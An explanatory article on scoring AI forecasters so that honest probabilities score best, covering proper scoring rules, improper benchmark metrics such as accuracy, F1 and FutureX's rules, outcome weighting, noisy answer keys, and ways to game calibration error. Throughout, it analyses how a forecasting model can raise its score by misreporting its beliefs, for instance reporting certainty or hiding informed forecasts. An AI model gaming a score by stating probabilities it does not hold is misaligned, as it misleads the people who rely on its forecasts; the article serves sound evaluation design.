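# Scoring AI forecasters so that honest probability reports are their best strategy

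## What makes a score reward honest probabilities?

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the actual outcome into a number. Meteorologists were the first to use these rules, followed by psychologists, economists and machine learning developers. A forecaster that gains from a good score will report whatever probabilities score best on average, and under some natural formulas those are not the probabilities it believes. Statisticians call a rule proper when no report does better on average than the honest one. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". John McCarthy stated the condition in its present form in 1956.

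Whether a score rewards honest probabilities now matters in practice for AI, because AI systems forecast about as well as professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports on a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The individual results were less even than the team results, with four of the ten professionals finishing ahead of every bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result for several systems on the institute's own benchmark. That comparison is weaker because the institute last collected predictions from superforecasters, people with an outstanding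 record in forecasting tournaments, in 2024 and extrapolates from them.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes in *Not So Fast* that AI systems match the best human forecasters. It reports that language models have not equalled superforecasters in its client work, but admits that the sample is small. It also cited the large leads of Metaculus' professional forecasters, which have since nearly disappeared. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems that now match the best humans.

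Scores are used both to rank AI forecasters and to train them. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), the platform scores major models on a fixed prompt and pays bot developers $175,000 a year in prizes. Language models learn to predict the next piece of text by being fitted with the log score, which Waghmare and Ziegel note is the same as maximum likelihood. If the formula rewards a false report, the leaderboard will reward it too, and training will push models towards it.

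### Belief, report and expected score

Call the forecaster's belief q: the probability distribution it would give if it had no reason to distort. Call its report p: the probabilities it states. Any difference between them is a misreport, whatever the cause. If outcome i happens, the forecaster receives the score S(p, i). Before the outcome is known, it can only work out an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by what it believes:

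S(p, q) = q₁ S(p, 1) + q₂ S(p, 2) + … + qₙ S(p, n)

Let S(p, q) be the expected score of a forecaster who believes q and reports p. When higher scores are better, a rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every belief q and every report p. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), which became the standard treatment, uses these definitions. The distinction matters because a rule that gives every report a score of zero is proper but provides no reason to be honest. Some writers, including Neyman (2024) in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, use "proper" to mean "strictly proper". A rule is improper if, for some belief, a false report has a better expected score than the honest one.

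Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. The obvious way to pay it is by the probability it placed on what actually happened: p if the event occurs, 1 − p if it does not. Its expected score is then

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, and the score is the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Their expected score rises with the reported probability p, so the best report is 100%. That report scores 0.70 on average, while the honest 70% scores 0.58. If the forecaster's belief is below 50%, the best report is 0%. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses the example of rolling a six with a fair die, where a report of 5% scores 0.80 on average and the true probability of one in six scores 0.72.

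Now score the same forecaster by the squared distance between its report and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. This is the Brier score for a single event, and lower is better. The expected score is

0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² = 0.21 + (p − 0.7)²

The squared term is zero only at p = 0.7. The average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. No report can bring the average penalty below 0.21, because the event itself is uncertain.

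### The Brier, log and spherical rules

Three strictly proper rules come up often. In the table, i is the outcome that happened, and oⱼ is 1 if j = i and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Two outcomes, with p on the event | Many outcomes | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | (1 − p)² if it happens; p² if not | Σⱼ (pⱼ − oⱼ)² = 1 − 2pᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ² | lower |
| Log | ln p if it happens; ln(1 − p) if not | ln pᵢ | higher |
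| Spherical | p / √(p² + (1 − p)²) if it happens; (1 − p) / √(p² + (1 − p)²) if not | pᵢ / √(Σⱼ pⱼ²) | higher |

On a yes-or-no question, the many-outcome formula for the Brier score gives twice the single-event figure, because it counts both the error on "yes" and the equal error on "no". This doesn't change the forecaster's incentives, but published Brier scores are comparable only if they follow the same convention.

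The spherical rule, which came out of psychology in the 1960s, pays the probability on the outcome and then divides by the length of the whole report. The division repairs the naive score: piling probability onto one outcome raises the top of the fraction, but it raises the bottom as well. For a belief of 70%, the expected scores under the four rules are these:

| Report | Probability on the outcome (higher better) | Brier (lower better) | Log (higher better) | Spherical (higher better) |
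|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.693 | 0.707 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.21 | −0.611 | 0.762 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.25 | −0.765 | 0.729 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.30 | −∞ | 0.700 |

The Brier score penalizes a 20-point misreport equally in either direction. The log score penalizes overconfidence much more heavily, and the penalty is infinite if a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens. By Metaculus' figures, moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 if it is wrong. Metaculus keeps yes-or-no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% so that no score is infinite. The log score also depends only on the probability given to what happened, not on how the forecaster spread the rest. With more than two outcomes, it is the only strictly proper rule with this property, up to a change of scale or an added constant.

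### Every proper rule comes from a convex function

Infinitely many other rules are proper, and one construction produces them all. The construction is easiest to see with two outcomes and a rule under which higher scores are better.

For a fixed report p, the expected score is q S(p, 1) + (1 − q) S(p, 0), a straight line in the forecaster's belief q. The line runs from S(p, 0), the score for "no", at q = 0 to S(p, 1), the score for "yes", at q = 1. Each report has its own line, so choosing a report means choosing a line.

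For any belief, the forecaster does best with the line that is highest at that point. The greatest heights for all beliefs q from 0 to 1 form a curve, G(q). This curve is convex, or bowl-shaped, because the upper edge of any collection of straight lines is convex. If the rule is proper, no line is higher at a belief of 70% than the line for a report of 70%, so that line touches the curve there. The line is a tangent because it never rises above the curve, which is the upper edge of all the lines.

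The naive score fails this test. All its lines cross at a belief of 50%, and their upper edge is a V formed by the lines for reports of 0% and 100%. The line for a report of 70% lies below the V everywhere except at the crossing point.

The construction also runs backwards. Take any convex curve G, draw its tangent at p, and read off the height of the tangent at q = 1 and at q = 0. Those two heights are the scores for a report of p. With n outcomes the tangent is a plane, and its heights at the corners, where one outcome is certain, give

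S(p, i) = G(p) + G′ᵢ(p) − Σⱼ pⱼ G′ⱼ(p)

where G′ᵢ is the slope of G as the probability of outcome i grows. McCarthy found this characterisation and the statistician Leonard Savage developed it in 1971; Gneiting and Raftery gave it a rigorous form. Apart from technical conditions on infinite scores, a rule is proper exactly when it arises from a convex G in this way, and strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, with no straight stretches.

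G has straight stretches where different reports lead to the same action. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, show that almost any decision problem produces a proper rule if one takes the action that would be best if the report were true and scores the forecaster by the resulting loss. Suppose an organiser cancels an outdoor concert whenever the chance of rain is above 40%. A forecaster scored by the organiser's losses has no reason to lie, but one who believes the chance is 90% does just as well by reporting 50%, since both reports lead to cancellation. G is therefore a straight line above 40%, and the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

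The same picture shows what a lie costs. An honest forecaster with belief q expects G(q). If it reports p instead, it expects the height of the tangent drawn at p, measured above q. Its expected loss is the gap between the two:

loss = G(q) − G(p) − Σⱼ G′ⱼ(p)(qⱼ − pⱼ)

Mathematicians call this gap a Bregman divergence. For the Brier score, with its sign reversed so that higher is better, an honest forecaster expects G(q) = Σⱼ qⱼ² − 1, and the slopes at p are 2pⱼ. So

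loss = Σⱼ qⱼ² − Σⱼ pⱼ² − 2 Σⱼ pⱼ(qⱼ − pⱼ) = Σⱼ (qⱼ − pⱼ)²

The penalty is the squared distance between belief and report. In the single-event version it is (q − p)², which for a belief of 70% and a report of 100% gives 0.09, the difference between 0.21 and 0.30. For the log score, G(q) = Σⱼ qⱼ ln qⱼ and the slopes are ln pⱼ + 1. The ones cancel, because belief and report both sum to one, and what remains is

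loss = Σⱼ qⱼ ln(qⱼ / pⱼ)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, information theory's usual measure of how far one distribution is from another. For the spherical rule, G is the length of the vector q, and the loss is that length times one minus the cosine of the angle between belief and report.

These penalties are small when the report is close to the forecaster's belief. Reporting 75% with a belief of 70% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0025, which would be very hard to notice given the variation in outcomes. Strict propriety makes the honest report the best one in expectation, but it doesn't determine how much worse other reports score. That depends on how sharply G curves, which differs from rule to rule.

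Neyman points out that the same formula also applies when q is the true distribution and the forecaster sincerely but wrongly believes p. The gap is then the score the forecaster loses on average because of its error. One rule can therefore both encourage honesty and rank accuracy, but a score alone doesn't show whether a forecaster lied or was honestly mistaken. Waghmare and Ziegel add that when all the forecasters are somewhat mistaken, different proper rules can rank them differently, even with unlimited data.

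### What the guarantee takes for granted

Dawid and Musio present forecast scoring as a game against Nature. The forecaster quotes a probability distribution, Nature reveals the outcome, and the forecaster receives a penalty. Honesty is the best strategy in this game only if four conditions hold.

1. The forecaster maximises its expected score. One that dislikes risk may shade its report towards 50%, where the Brier score is the same whatever happens. One that only wants to finish first has a different aim again.
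2. It is paid that very score. Multiplying the score by a positive constant is harmless, and so is adding an amount that depends only on the outcome. Most other adjustments are not safe. Meteorologists, for example, often take a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast and divide it by the improvement that a perfect forecast would have made over the same reference. Gneiting and Raftery warn that the resulting "skill score" is generally improper, even when the score underneath it is proper.
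3. The true outcome decides the score. If a careless judge records the wrong answer one time in ten, a forecaster with a belief of 70% does best to report 66%, because that is the chance of the judge recording "yes" (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3).
4. The forecaster cannot affect the outcome. The proof holds q fixed while p varies, and it fails if announcing p changes q.

Under a score that rewards honest probabilities, a forecaster expects to do best by reporting its belief even if that belief is poor, because it uses the same belief to calculate its expected score.

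### What "belief" means for a language model

"Belief" is harder to define for a language model than for a person. The working definition here is the model's best predictive distribution given what it has seen. Researchers estimate this distribution from the model's stated probabilities, its choices or its internal activity.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that these estimates have something in common. Smolin and Wilder asked models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet at given odds. They then assumed that all of a model's answers about a case depended on a single hidden number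 between 0 and 1, inferred that number from some of the answers, and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ordered cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. Stated probabilities were fairly good measurements of the hidden number, and were best in the most capable models.

So asking a strong model for a probability is a reasonable way to learn its belief, at least when nothing rewards a distorted answer. Smolin and Wilder questioned the models without training them on a score, so we can't assume their result holds after such training. They also found that the inferred belief shifts as a model reasons. The relevant belief for scoring is the one the model has reached when it answers.

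Other work is more cautious about treating stated probabilities as beliefs. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites evidence that models' stated credences violate basic axioms of probability. It also cites an argument that one verbal report is not enough to attribute a belief, and that the supposed belief should be accurate, coherent, uniform and actually in use. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests the last condition by checking whether a nearly rational agent with the stated probabilities could act as the model does. Nor do measurements inside the model settle whether it has a definite credence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reads probabilities off a model's internal representations and treats them as estimates of how far the model supports a claim, with no single well-defined credence behind them. These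 estimates were seldom exactly coherent, though modest adjustments usually made them so.

A scoring formula that favours certainty can distort a model's reports whether or not the model misreports deliberately. A model might hold a belief of 70%, work out that the formula favours certainty, and say 100%. That is deliberate misreporting, and the 70% should still show in its bets and other decisions. But training can also produce the 100% without the model ever representing the formula. If the reward is the probability placed on the actual outcome, each update makes confident answers a little more likely because they earned more reward, until the model says 100%. Its bets may have shifted along with its reports, in which case the distortion can be detected only by comparing the reports with what the evidence supported.

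The mathematics is the same in both cases because it concerns which report earns the highest score, not how the forecaster arrives at it. The diagnosis differs, and a mismatch between a model's words and its choices does not prove intent. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models sometimes gave numerically different answers based on the same underlying belief, because they converted that belief to numbers on a different scale for each way of posing the question.

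## Which scores for a single question reward a false probability?

Suppose a forecaster believes that a football match has a 50% chance of a home win, a 30% chance of a draw and a 20% chance of an away win, or (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Some common metrics give a false report a better expected score than the honest one. Others give the honest report the best expected score, but many false reports tie with it. The table shows the expected scores, with the Brier score for comparison.

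| Metric | Honest report | Best report | Score of the best report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the top choice | 0.50 | any with the home win on top | 0.50 | proper, not strictly |
| Top-2 (outcome among the two likeliest) | 0.80 | any with the home win and draw as top two | 0.80 | proper, not strictly |
| Probability on the outcome | 0.38 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.50 | improper |
| Absolute error (lower better) | 1.24 | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | improper |
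| F1, naming every option reported at 50% or more | 0.50 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.53 | improper |
| Brier (lower better) | 0.62 | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.62 | strictly proper |

### Probability on the outcome and absolute error

If a forecaster's score is the probability it gave to the outcome that happened, its best strategy is to report certainty, with three outcomes just as with two. For a forecaster that believes the probabilities are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the expected score of a report (p₁, p₂, p₃) is 0.5p₁ + 0.3p₂ + 0.2p₃, which is highest when p₁ is 1. Reporting a certain home win would still be best if the forecaster's belief were (0.34, 0.33, 0.33).

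*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) warns that the naive linear score, which is the probability given to the actual outcome, favours forecasts that are too concentrated. Doubling that probability and subtracting the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible outcomes corrects this by penalising concentration. The result is the Brier score, apart from a constant and a change of sign.

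Absolute error looks like a different metric. It adds up the gaps between the reported probabilities and the outcome coded as 0s and 1s. If outcome i happens, the gap on i is 1 − pᵢ. The gaps on the other outcomes also add up to 1 − pᵢ, because the report sums to one. The total is 2(1 − pᵢ), so absolute error has the same best report as the linear score. (It behaves differently when the outcome is itself a set of shares.)

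A designer can end up with absolute error by accident, by taking the square root of each question's Brier score. On a yes-or-no question, that root is 1 − p if the event happens and p if it doesn't, which is the absolute error, so the score is no longer proper.

### Accuracy and top-k

Accuracy gives one point if the option with the highest reported probability happens. Every report that ranks the home win first has an expected score of 0.5, the maximum. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) proves that the rule is proper but not strictly proper, provided that ties go to a single option. Top-k grading is even looser. With k = 2, the report (0.35, 0.60, 0.05) wrongly makes the draw the favourite but still gets the maximum expected score of 0.8.

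So a forecaster paid by accuracy has no reason to lie, but no reason to get the number right either. Suppose it faces many yes-or-no questions, each with a 70% chance of "yes":

| Report on every question | Accuracy | Brier (lower better) | Log (higher better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 70% | 0.246 | −0.685 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.210 | −0.611 |
| 99% | 70% | 0.294 | −1.389 |

Accuracy scores a 51% forecast the same as a 99% forecast. It also scores any two forecasts below 50% the same, which makes it nearly useless for rare events. If one forecaster gives a major earthquake a 5% chance and another gives it 0.01%, both count as predicting "no".

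In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) nevertheless defend accuracy as a sanity check, though never as the main metric on yes-or-no questions. That seems right, because accuracy is easy to interpret and a low score on questions with a clear favourite is a sign that something is broken. Accuracy is also the natural measure when the user needs only one pick and every wrong pick is equally bad.

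Accuracy needs to be reported with another measure. *FutureSim*, a benchmark that replays world events from January to March 2026 for AI agents, reports that the best agent had an accuracy of 25%. Many agents were worse calibrated than a predictor that always gives the same probability, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

### F1 and answers that name several options

Some benchmarks let the forecaster name several options and grade the list by F1:

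F1 = 2 × (correct options named) / (options named + options that are correct)

The measure is meant for questions with several right answers. On the football match, naming only the home win gives an expected score of 2 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.50. Naming the home win and the draw gives 2 × 0.8 / 3 = 0.53, and naming all three results gives 0.50 again. The forecaster therefore does best by naming two results that can't both happen. When only one option is correct, naming the second most likely option as well raises the expected score whenever it is more than half as likely as the first.

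F1 is computed on a list of options, so the grader must first convert the reported probabilities into a list. If the grader lists every option reported at 50% or more, an honest forecaster's list contains only the home win, and the forecaster can raise its expected F1 by increasing its reported probability for the draw to 50%, so that the draw is listed too. The grader could instead score the list that would have the highest expected F1 if the reported probabilities were correct. Honesty is then a best strategy, by the same argument that turns any decision problem into a proper scoring rule, but many other reports produce the same list and so get the same score.

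On a yes-or-no question, naming both answers would guarantee an F1 score of two-thirds, which beats the expected score from naming one unless the forecaster is more than two-thirds sure of it. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by giving zero to any answer that names both, but it doesn't prevent the same strategy on questions with more options. One of its sample questions is about a match between two Japanese football clubs. The options are a win for either side or a draw, and the instructions for that type of question allow more than one answer.

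*ForeSci* (2026), which tests AI agents on predictions about AI research, applies F1 to the separate claims in a written answer. Adding a claim raises the expected score, roughly, when the claim's probability of being right is more than half the F1 of the answer so far. An agent whose answer would score 0.6 therefore benefits from adding a claim it thinks is probably false, such as one with a 35% chance of being right. *ForeSci* also grades whether the answer's conclusion matches what later happened, how well visible evidence supports it and how persuasive it is, but none of these grades removes the incentive within F1.

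### What FutureX and similar benchmarks elicit

FutureX is a live benchmark that puts about 500 questions a week to AI agents. *FutureX* (2025) sets out the grading rules, and Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) presented the benchmark at ICLR, a machine learning conference. It was still running weekly rounds in May 2026, when *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) reported an agent's results on it. The rules differ by type of question:

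| Question | Published rule | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| One right option | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | the likeliest option |
| Several options may be right | F1 | the list with the highest expected F1 |
| Top-k ranking | 1 if the whole order is right, otherwise 0.8 × the share of items in common | mainly the k items likeliest to make the list |
| A number | 1 − (error / σ)², but never below 0, with σ the standard deviation over the past week | roughly the middle of the likeliest cluster of values |

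None of these rules uses a probability. An agent that is 51% sure and one that is 99% sure give the same answer and get the same score, so a high rank on FutureX is evidence of good picks but little evidence that the agent can estimate how reliable they are.

The best answers under the rules for lists and numbers are also odd. One of *FutureX*'s sample questions for the F1 format asks who will win the King of the Mountains jersey at the 2025 Tour de France. Only one option can be right, yet an agent undecided between two riders should name both. Elsewhere, *FutureX* describes a harsher rule for the same questions, under which leaving out a right answer halves the score and including a wrong one reduces it to zero. If the grading code follows that rule, the agent should name only one rider.

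For rankings, the rule amounts to 0.8 times the overlap, plus 0.2 if the order is perfect. A nearly correct order earns no extra credit, so a top ten with two neighbours swapped scores 0.8, the same as if the whole list were reversed.

FutureX scores numerical forecasts by squared error with a floor, and the floor changes which report is best. Suppose an agent thinks a price has a 60% chance of being 100 and a 40% chance of being 110, and σ is 2. Under ordinary squared error, the best report is the mean, 104. Under the FutureX rule, 104 always scores zero because it is more than σ away from both values. The best report is 100, which has an expected score of 0.6.

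FutureX weights its four difficulty levels at 10, 20, 30 and 40% in the overall score. These weights give forecasters no reason to report a false probability, because they depend on the question and not on how it turns out. They do make the overall score depend mostly on open-ended questions. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) reports that its agent scored 60.9 overall in a March 2026 round, with 71.4 on the easiest level and 45.9 on the hardest.

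The choice of metric has also affected which questions FutureX includes. In one week it cut the yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and similar sites from 193 to 36, because a random guess gets half of them right. That is more a weakness of accuracy as a metric than of the questions. If forecasters report probabilities, a Brier score can distinguish one who reports 60% from one who reports 90% on the same yes-or-no question.

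Other benchmarks do ask for probabilities. AI Prophet's *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets* lists the Brier score as a core metric and adds the returns from betting on a model's probabilities. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recommends proper scoring rules for probabilities and ordinary error measures for single-number forecasts. Han and colleagues train their agents on the Brier score for yes-or-no questions, then test them on a daily benchmark graded by F1 and a floored squared error. Improvement on that benchmark shows that the agents got better at picking answers. The evidence that their probabilities improved comes from a separate test, where Han and colleagues report better Brier scores.

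### Additions that break a proper rule

Designers often start from a proper rule and add something to it. The sum of two proper rules is proper, and if one of them is strictly proper, so is the sum. Adding an improper term usually makes the total improper. Suppose an organiser pays the Brier score, with its sign reversed, plus a bonus equal to the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who believes the probabilities for the football match are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) then maximises their expected score by reporting about (0.58, 0.28, 0.13).

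Even a tiny bonus can reward a false probability if it has a threshold. For example, the single-event Brier score could be combined with a bonus for giving at least 90% to an event that then happens. A forecaster who believes 85% loses only 0.0025 in expected Brier score by reporting 90%, and has an 85% chance of getting the bonus. Any bonus above 0.003 makes the misreport worthwhile.

Ahmadian studies a more tempting addition, a penalty for a wrong top choice. The penalty is meant to fix the Brier score's ranking, which sometimes puts a forecast with a wrong top choice above one with a right top choice. Lower Brier scores are better. In one example, a forecast with the right top choice scores 0.653, while the forecast (0.51, 0.49, 0) scores 0.520 when the second outcome happens. A large enough penalty puts every forecast with a right top choice ahead of every forecast with a wrong one.

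Whether the penalty is safe depends on how the grader treats ties. One convention counts a forecast as right if the outcome is any of the options tied for first place. A uniform report ties everything, so it never pays the penalty. For the belief (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and a penalty of weight λ, the expected totals are:

| Report | Brier part | Chance of the penalty | Total (lower better) |
|---|---|---|---|
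| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.620 | 0.5 | 0.620 + 0.5λ |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.640 | 0.2 | 0.640 + 0.2λ |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | 0.667 | 0 | 0.667 |

The uniform report beats the truth once λ exceeds about 0.093, the figure Ahmadian gives. Giving equal probabilities to only the top two options beats the truth from about 0.067, and the uniform report becomes the best of the three at about 0.133. The penalty is meant to score every right pick above every wrong one, which with three outcomes requires a λ of at least one sixth (0.167). A λ that large also makes the uniform report best for this belief. An earlier paper by Ahmadian and colleagues set λ at two thirds, and its released code uses this convention for ties.

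Under the convention, any positive penalty rewards a false report for some beliefs. For example, a forecaster who believes (0.41, 0.39, 0.20) can report (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) instead. This worsens its expected score by 0.0002 before the penalty, but cuts its chance of a penalty from 59% to 20%.

Counting every tie as wrong also rewards a false report. A forecaster that believes (0.5, 0.5, 0) would always be penalized for reporting that honestly, but only half the time for reporting (0.51, 0.49, 0).

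Strict propriety returns if only one option in a tie gets credit, chosen by an order fixed in advance, such as the question's own listing order. The penalty is then ordinary accuracy, which is proper. The honest report does at least as well as any other on the penalty and strictly better on the Brier part, so its total is strictly better whatever the weight. Ahmadian checked this on 3,000 random beliefs over 13 outcomes. The uniform report beat the honest report on 2,999 of them with the published penalty and generous ties, but on none with the fixed order.

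Ahmadian notes that a trained classifier with real-valued outputs almost never produces an exact tie, so the flaw is unlikely to have affected published experiments. But a language model that states its probabilities in whole percentages can produce a tie whenever one would improve its score.

### Weighting by outcome

A constant multiplier on the score is harmless, but one that depends on what happened is not. Let the weight be w₁ if the event happens and w₀ if it doesn't. A forecaster with belief q who reports p expects a weighted Brier penalty of

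w₁q(1 − p)² + w₀(1 − q)p²

The slope of this expression in p is −2w₁q(1 − p) + 2w₀(1 − q)p. Setting it to zero gives the best report:

p = w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q))

With double weight on "yes", a forecaster that believes 50% reports 67%. With ten times the weight, a forecaster that believes 1% reports 9%. The forecaster multiplies its honest odds by w₁/w₀.

The same thing happens under any strictly proper rule, not just the Brier score. Weighting the outcomes has the same effect as changing the forecaster's probabilities for them, so the forecaster does best to report the changed probabilities. An organiser who knows the weights can recover the original belief by dividing the reported odds by w₁/w₀, so the weights cause trouble when nobody has noticed them.

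Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, found that the common practice of rewarding forecasters as soon as the answer is known can reward a false probability. In their example, Alice leads a best-of-three series by one win to none, and the question is whether she will win the series. If she wins the second match, the answer is "yes" and the forecaster gets its reward at once. The answer can only be "no" after a third match. A forecaster that prefers earlier rewards therefore has a reason to overstate the probability of "yes".

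Suppose a reward after the second match is worth 1 + r times the same reward after the third, and let e be the chance that Alice wins the second match. Under the Brier score the best report is

p = (q + er) / (1 + er)

If the players are evenly matched, e is 0.5 and Alice's true chance is 75%. With r at 10%, the best report is 76.2%. If the forecaster values the earlier reward twice as much as the later one, the best report is 83.3%. For the question of whether Bob will win, the best report is below his true chance, because that question can resolve early only as "no".

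The same happens when forecasters predict when an event will occur. Hoga and Lehmann prove that under a version of the Brier score for dates, an impatient forecaster does best by shifting its forecast earlier. They find strong evidence in Metaculus tournament data that human forecasters respond to this incentive, and they infer that existing forecasts of such events probably overstate the chance that the event happens early. They consider four remedies and conclude that the problem is hard to avoid when an event has no scheduled date.

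The choice of questions can have the same effect as impatience on outcome weights. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier benchmark had resolved before their deadline. Suppose a question asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. A benchmark from 2024 can include it only if the answer is "yes", so "no" has a weight of zero and the best report is 100%.

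Missing answers can also reward a false probability. Han and colleagues discard questions whose answers are not available on schedule, and over five days this removed 36% of them. If 80% of "yes" answers arrived in time but only 50% of "no" answers, a model trained on the remaining questions would score best by reporting 62% when it believed 50%. Han and colleagues' rule for numerical questions also weights scores by the outcome, because its tolerance for error depends on the standard deviation of eight recent values, the last of which is the outcome itself. A surprising jump therefore makes the grading of that question more lenient. If a price has been flat for a week, a forecast of "no change" scores at least 0.11 however far the price jumps, while a forecast of a jump that doesn't happen scores zero.

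### Wrongly recorded outcomes

A forecaster scored against a faulty record does best to predict the record. If each yes-or-no answer has a chance η of being flipped, the best report for a belief of q, under any strictly proper rule, is

η + (1 − 2η)q

This always lies between η and 1 − η, so extreme probabilities never pay.

Errors in the recorded answers matter most under the log score. Suppose 1% of recorded answers are wrong and a forecaster is 99.9% sure of "yes". The record will say "no" about 1.1% of the time, nearly always by mistake, and an honest forecaster loses 6.9 points each time. Reporting 99.9% gives an expected log score of −0.077, compared with −0.063 for capping the report at 98% and −0.060 for the best report, 98.9%. Under the single-event Brier score, reporting 99.9% is only 0.0001 worse in expectation than the best report.

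Paleka and colleagues work out how much a forecaster gains by clamping, which means keeping all its reports between t and 1 − t and leaving those inside the range alone. They assume that true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that near-certain events are rare. Clamping still improves the average log score, and the best limit is

t = 2η / (1 + 2η)

The best range is about 2% to 98% when 1% of answers are wrong, and about 9% to 91% when 5% are wrong. The average gain per question is 2η − ln(1 + 2η), which is only 0.005 at a 5% error rate. The gain would be larger on a set with many near-certain questions, because a wrong record lowers the score most on those.

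Error rates of this size do occur. Paleka and colleagues cite a rate of 1 to 5% when an AI search tool determines the answers, as well as repeated mistaken or disputed rulings on the prediction market Polymarket. At those rates, a model that never reports a probability above 95% may be underconfident about real events or may have adapted to errors in the answer key, and its log score alone isn't enough to tell which.

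## Can calibration error and ranking measures be gamed?

Calibration error and ranking measures can both be gamed because they grade a whole set of questions together, whereas a scoring rule grades each question separately. A forecaster can improve its grade by changing its report on one question to suit its reports on the others.

### Expected calibration error

A forecaster is calibrated if 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. The grader sorts the reports into bins, usually ranges such as 60–70%, and compares the average report in each bin with the share of its events that happened:

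ECE = Σ_b (n_b / T) × |average report in bin b − share of events in bin b that happened|

Here T is the number of questions and n_b is the number in bin b. Zero is the best score. Theorists often give each distinct report value its own bin.

Paleka and colleagues use a papal election to show how calibration can penalise a useful forecast. There are 100 cardinals, and a question about each one asks whether he will become pope. A forecaster that gives every cardinal 1% fills a single bin, in which one event in 100 happens, so its ECE is zero. A better-informed forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and the other 95 cardinals 0.5% each, and a front-runner wins. In the 10% bin, 20% of the events happened, and in the 0.5% bin none did. The scores per question are:

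| Report | ECE (lower better) | Brier (lower better) | Log (higher better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0.0099 | −0.056 |
| 10% for five, 0.5% for the rest | 0.0098 | 0.0085 | −0.032 |

The informed forecaster gets a worse ECE whichever cardinal wins. If one of the other 95 had won, the informed forecaster's ECE would still have been about 0.01, and giving every cardinal 1% would still have scored zero. A forecaster with the informed beliefs is therefore certain to improve its ECE by hiding them and reporting 1% for everyone.

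Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, prove that on every calibration measure known before theirs, replacing all the reports with their average never increases the measured error, whatever the outcomes. In one of their examples, the true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds, and each report value has its own bin. An honest forecaster almost never repeats a number, so each bin holds one event, and the forecaster's expected calibration error (ECE) is at least one third. A forecaster that says 50% every time would have an average ECE of about 0.013 on 1,000 questions.

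Wider bins reduce the problem without removing it. With ten bins of equal width, the honest forecaster's calibration error on the same questions would average about 0.025, still twice that of a constant 50% forecast. Changing only the number of bins can also reverse which of two neural networks looks better calibrated, as Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*.

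### Offsetting earlier misses

A forecaster that learns each answer before the next report is due can also use later reports to cancel earlier errors. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three equal blocks of questions, for example 100 fair coin flips, then 100 questions whose answer is certain to be "no", then 100 whose answer is certain to be "yes".

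An honest forecaster reports 50% on the 100 coin flips, then 0% on the questions it knows will be "no", then 100% on those it knows will be "yes". If 56 of the coin flips come up "yes", its ECE is one third of 0.06, or 0.02. A strategic forecaster also reports 50% on the coin flips, but then reports 50% on 12 of the questions it knows will be "no". Exactly 56 of the 112 events it gave 50% happened, so its ECE is zero. If too few coin flips had come up "yes", it would have reported 50% on some of the questions it knew would be "yes" instead. The 12 false reports worsen its average Brier score by 0.01, even though they improve its ECE.

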